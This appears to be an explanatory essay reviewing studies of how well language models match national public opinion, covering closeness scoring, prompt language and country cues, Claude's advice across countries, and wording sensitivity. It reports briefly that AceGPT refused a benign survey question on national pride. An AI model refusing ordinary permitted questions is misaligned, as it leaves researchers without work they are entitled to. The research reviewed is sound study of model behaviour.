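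To train a model on survey answers, a developer turns each question and its national result into a practice example. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model gives similar answers on its own. But the model may learn only to fill in questionnaires, which are a poor guide to concrete decisions. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, questionnaire answers predicted which of two values people would put first only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even a model that reproduced the questionnaires perfectly might be poor at predicting how the same people would weigh privacy against safety at a particular station.

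In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model checks its draft answers against written principles and revises them. Training then makes answers like the revised ones more likely. A developer could write different principles for Germany and China, and outsiders could read and challenge them more easily than thousands of training examples. But principles leave many questions unanswered. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) quotes one that required the model to choose the "least discriminatory" response. That would count against an ethnic watchlist, but it gives little guidance on a system that scans everyone alike.

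It also matters who writes the principles. Pourdavood points out that the roughly 1,000 people who contributed to a public constitution for a language model were all Americans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about how companies should adjust AI output. Respondents in both countries most supported adjustments for accuracy and safety, but Germans were more hesitant about correcting bias or promoting an ideal of a better society.

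### How researchers score closeness

Researchers measure how closely a model matches a country's attitudes by asking it survey questions and comparing its distribution of answers with the population's. They can get the model's distribution by reading off the probability it gives each option, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model to state percentages.

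Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, ask for percentages. Suppose a model says that 50 percent of people accept facial recognition, 30 percent are neutral and 20 percent oppose it. The German figures in the four-country survey were 38, 31 and 31. To turn the model's distribution into the German one, 12 percent of people would have to move from "accept" to "neutral", and 11 percent from "neutral" to "oppose". That makes 23 points of movement. The maximum is 200, which would require everyone to move two steps, so the score is:

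closeness = 1 − 23/200 = 0.885

The researchers then average this score over all the questions. The table shows the same calculation for two other distributions, using 67, 24 and 9 percent for China so that the rounded figures add up to 100.

| Distribution | Accept, neutral, oppose (percent) | Closeness to Germany | Closeness to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the example | 50, 30, 20 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
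| Model that always accepts | 100, 0, 0 | 0.535 | 0.790 |
| German public | 38, 31, 31 | 1.000 | 0.745 |

High scores are easy to get. A model scores 0.79 for China if it represents everyone there as accepting facial recognition, even though a third of the population does not. By this measure, the model is closer to the Chinese public than the German public is. A score therefore means little without a comparison, such as other countries' scores.

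Durmus and colleagues used a different formula, which ignores the order of the options. Confusing "definitely" with "probably" therefore counts against a model as much as confusing "definitely" with "definitely not". Scores from the two studies aren't comparable.

### What a country's name and language can do

The early results are now mainly of historical interest. Durmus and colleagues compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. When they didn't name a country, the Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Naming China or Russia brought its answers closer to those of people there, but translating the questions didn't. Even in Russian, its answers were still closer to American than to Russian opinion.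 *Which Humans?*, a paper from the same year by Atari and colleagues, also found that OpenAI's GPT models resembled Western publics most.

Newer models seem to respond more to language. Liu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on 144 WVS questions. Switching to the local language raised the score in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons across ten countries. The table shows the average scores of the eight models for China and Germany.

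| What the model received | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The question in English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| The question in the local language | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| The country's name, in English | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| The country's name and five real results, in English | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| The country's name and five real results, in the local language | 0.877 | 0.890 |

These gains are larger than they look, because the scores cover a narrow range. Without any help, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, its best country, and 0.786 for Egypt, its worst. With all the help in the last row, its score for China rose from 0.817 to 0.898, about the same as its unaided score for the United States. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.815 for China without help, so DeepSeek-R1's Chinese origin had given it almost no advantage.

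But a model that states percentages is only forecasting a poll. National adaptation requires the model's own judgement to change.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for its own rating, from 1 to 10, of how justifiable various acts are. For each country, they asked in the languages that interviewers had used for the same questions in the WVS or its European counterpart. The ratings varied between languages, but the differences between Western and other countries were smaller than in the surveys. On matters such as dodging fares and taking bribes, the ratings hardly differed between countries.

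If newer models behave the same way, a developer who relied on language alone would give German and Chinese operators advice that differed less than their publics' views do. The developer might not notice, because the answers would still vary between languages.

### Claude's advice in twelve countries

Pourdavood tested whether naming a country changes a model's advice, which is closer to what a station operator would want from it. The test used 55 WVS questions on which countries disagree strongly, each rewritten as a request for advice. For example, a question that asked people to rate homosexuality on a scale became a request from a parent whose son had just come out and whose own parents disapproved. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered each request once without a country and again after the words "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries, which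 included Germany but not China. Claude also rated the position implied by each answer on the survey's scale, and a human who checked 40 of these ratings largely agreed.

The country made almost no difference to Claude's answers. The average shift was about 0.11 standard deviations, and no country's shift was statistically significant. In three-quarters of the cases with survey data to compare, the rating didn't change. When it did change, it moved towards the country's actual attitudes 60 percent of the time, not much better than chance. Claude left the answer to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5 percent of cases. In the group of questions that included surveillance, it usually described several views and leaned towards one.

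This isn't obviously a failure. "I'm writing to you from Egypt" gives the user's location but not their beliefs, and the parent may be asking because they disagree with their neighbours. An explicit instruction to follow Egyptian attitudes might have had a larger effect. But the result shows that a developer can't expect Claude Sonnet 4 to adapt its values just because the prompt includes the user's location.

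When asked the survey questions directly, Claude gave answers that correlated most strongly with Germany's national averages (0.86). The United States came fourteenth (0.77). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answers fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10, or always justifiable, while the highest national average was 9.02.

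Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a national average can reach 10 only if everyone answers 10. In a country with an average of 9.02, many people must have answered 10, as Claude did. It would be fairer to compare Claude with individuals than with national averages.

The study also cannot show that Anthropic's written principles caused these positions. Pourdavood suggests that the principles create a "value floor", but had no version of Claude trained without them for comparison. Pourdavood acknowledges that the training text or human feedback could be responsible instead.

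### Country, class and community

National adaptation also assumes that countries are the right groups to adapt to. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested how much countries matter by giving ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and used its most common answer. They then scored how close each model's answers were to those of each of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel.

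A respondent's country explained between 7.3 and 27.8 percent of the variation in closeness to the models, depending on the model. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 personal characteristics explained together, including education, income and religion. Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap for any personal characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. Adjusting the samples so that every country had a similar mix of people barely reduced the national differences.

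This result is compatible with the earlier calculation that nationality accounts for only 8 percent of the variation between Chinese and German answers on facial recognition. Wightman and colleagues measured closeness to a model, averaged over dozens of questions, and averaging removes much of the noise in a single answer. Their result suggests that adapting models by country could correct a real mismatch, but it would leave a lot uncorrected, since at least 72 percent of the variation had other sources. Richer and better-educated people were closer to the models, and this pattern was largely the same across Europe, so a Bulgarian version of a model could still suit well-off Bulgarians best.

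The choice of questions also affects this result. On 21 questions about people's basic values, country explained much less for most models than on the full set, which also covers political and social issues. A developer who looked only at basic values could conclude that national adaptation hardly matters, but could reach the opposite conclusion by looking at political opinions.

The Asian data in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* show large differences within communities. On one measure of values, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as cultures differed from each other (0.354). Models imitated a community better when told to play one of its members, but even models trained for a particular culture matched it less well than a random sample of its real members. The imitations were too uniform and resembled adults under 45 more than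 older people.

They were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves believed. A model adapted in this way might give the Chinese operator people's guesses about what others in China think of cameras. If many people privately object but assume that everyone else approves, the model would overstate approval.

Training on local users' choices between two answers wouldn't easily solve this. In conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4 percent of users' explanations for preferring an answer mentioned agreement with its values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. A model trained on such choices would mostly learn what makes an answer helpful.

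### When the format changes the answer

All these scores depend on a model giving much the same answer however researchers present the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a four-option question, one step is a third of the scale, so a model would shift by about that much if it moved one step on a third of the questions.

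The models were also told to answer as people from particular countries would. With a prompt from earlier research, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. An automatically improved prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, people's answers were closer on average to those of people in another country than to those of a model imitating them.

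Liu and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they shuffled the options. The models' closeness scores for different countries correlated at 0.966 or higher with the original scores. Both findings can be true because the national survey data stay the same when the options move, so a model can change many of its answers and still be closest to mostly the same countries. Asking for percentages and providing examples may also have made the models' answers more stable.

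Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined 12 models' answers to ten questions about values. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between 30 wordings of the instructions. In 42 percent of cases, this noise was larger than the spread between the models' average answers. They didn't compare it with the spread between countries. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved one model, Mistral-7B, by as much as 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries.

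The broad pattern held. All ten models that answered enough questions to appear on the map, including those from China, were in the half associated with self-expression. But their exact positions were much less informative, and some models refused the questions that best distinguish cultures. AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused a question about national pride, so it has no position on the map.

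Consistent answers to a single wording can also be misleading, because the model may answer differently when the wording changes. In Pourdavood's test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer in all five runs on 40 of the 47 questions. When Nguyen and Ahmad varied the instructions for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, its answer about homosexuality differed from the original in 25 of 29 variations. The two tests used different models and methods, but only the second could show whether answers depended on wording.

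A missing option can create an apparent preference between nationalities. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, it ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. Bigman and Gray found the same problem in the Moral Machine, where people made the choices.

If a developer announces that a new version is 0.02 closer to Chinese opinion, the claim means little unless the gain holds when the answer options are reversed, the questions are reworded and a neutral option is offered. Even then, the developer would have to test the model on the tasks it will be used for.

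### Moral Machine dilemmas in other languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, gave 19 models 460 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine in each of 107 languages. For each of six factors, they compared how often the model and people saved one group, such as the younger one. They combined the six differences into one distance by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. A model that differed from people by 20 percentage points on every factor would have a distance of √(6 × 0.2²), or about 0.49. The maximum is about 2.45.

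Only three models, all from Meta's Llama family, had distances below 0.6. GPT-4o mini was the furthest from people, mainly because it nearly always chose the same side. For instance, it saved humans over pets every time, whereas some people save the pet. This shows a problem with matching the distribution of human choices. A car that always saved the larger group would score worse than one that varied its choices in the same proportions as people do, even though passengers might reasonably prefer the consistent car.

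The models' choices varied with the language, but the pattern didn't follow national culture in any obvious way. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model that best matched human choices, the Chinese answers clustered with the English and Finnish ones, and the German answers with the Italian and Ukrainian ones. The model was closer to human choices in Chinese (a distance of 0.38) than in English (0.58). *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) also found that models' preferences varied between languages and sometimes differed strongly from people's.

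These models are now old, and the researchers used machine translation. The ending of their prompt also pushed the models to pick a group, so the results can't show whether a model would otherwise have treated everyone equally. When the researchers reworded the dilemmas five times for two Llama models in 14 languages, at least four of the five answers agreed in 76 percent of cases.

### What developers and states require

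The main American developers have written rules for their models that apply across countries. The early constitution behind the model that Durmus and colleagues tested drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for its guidance. Claude Sonnet 4 is older than that document, so Pourdavood's results for it may not hold for models trained on the new constitution.

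OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, contains rules that neither users nor the companies building on its models can override. The autumn 2025 version listed persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that the models should never facilitate. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 were more specific and prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement. Taken literally, this ban would stop a German operator from using OpenAI's models even for an authorised search for a kidnapped child. It was therefore stricter than EU law, and made no allowance for public attitudes in either country.

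China's approach is national but doesn't rely on surveys. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services offered to the public in mainland China to follow "core socialist values". The measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also require providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity and belief, which on paper counts against an ethnic watchlist. They don't cover companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a tool that only the railway's own planners use could fall outside them.
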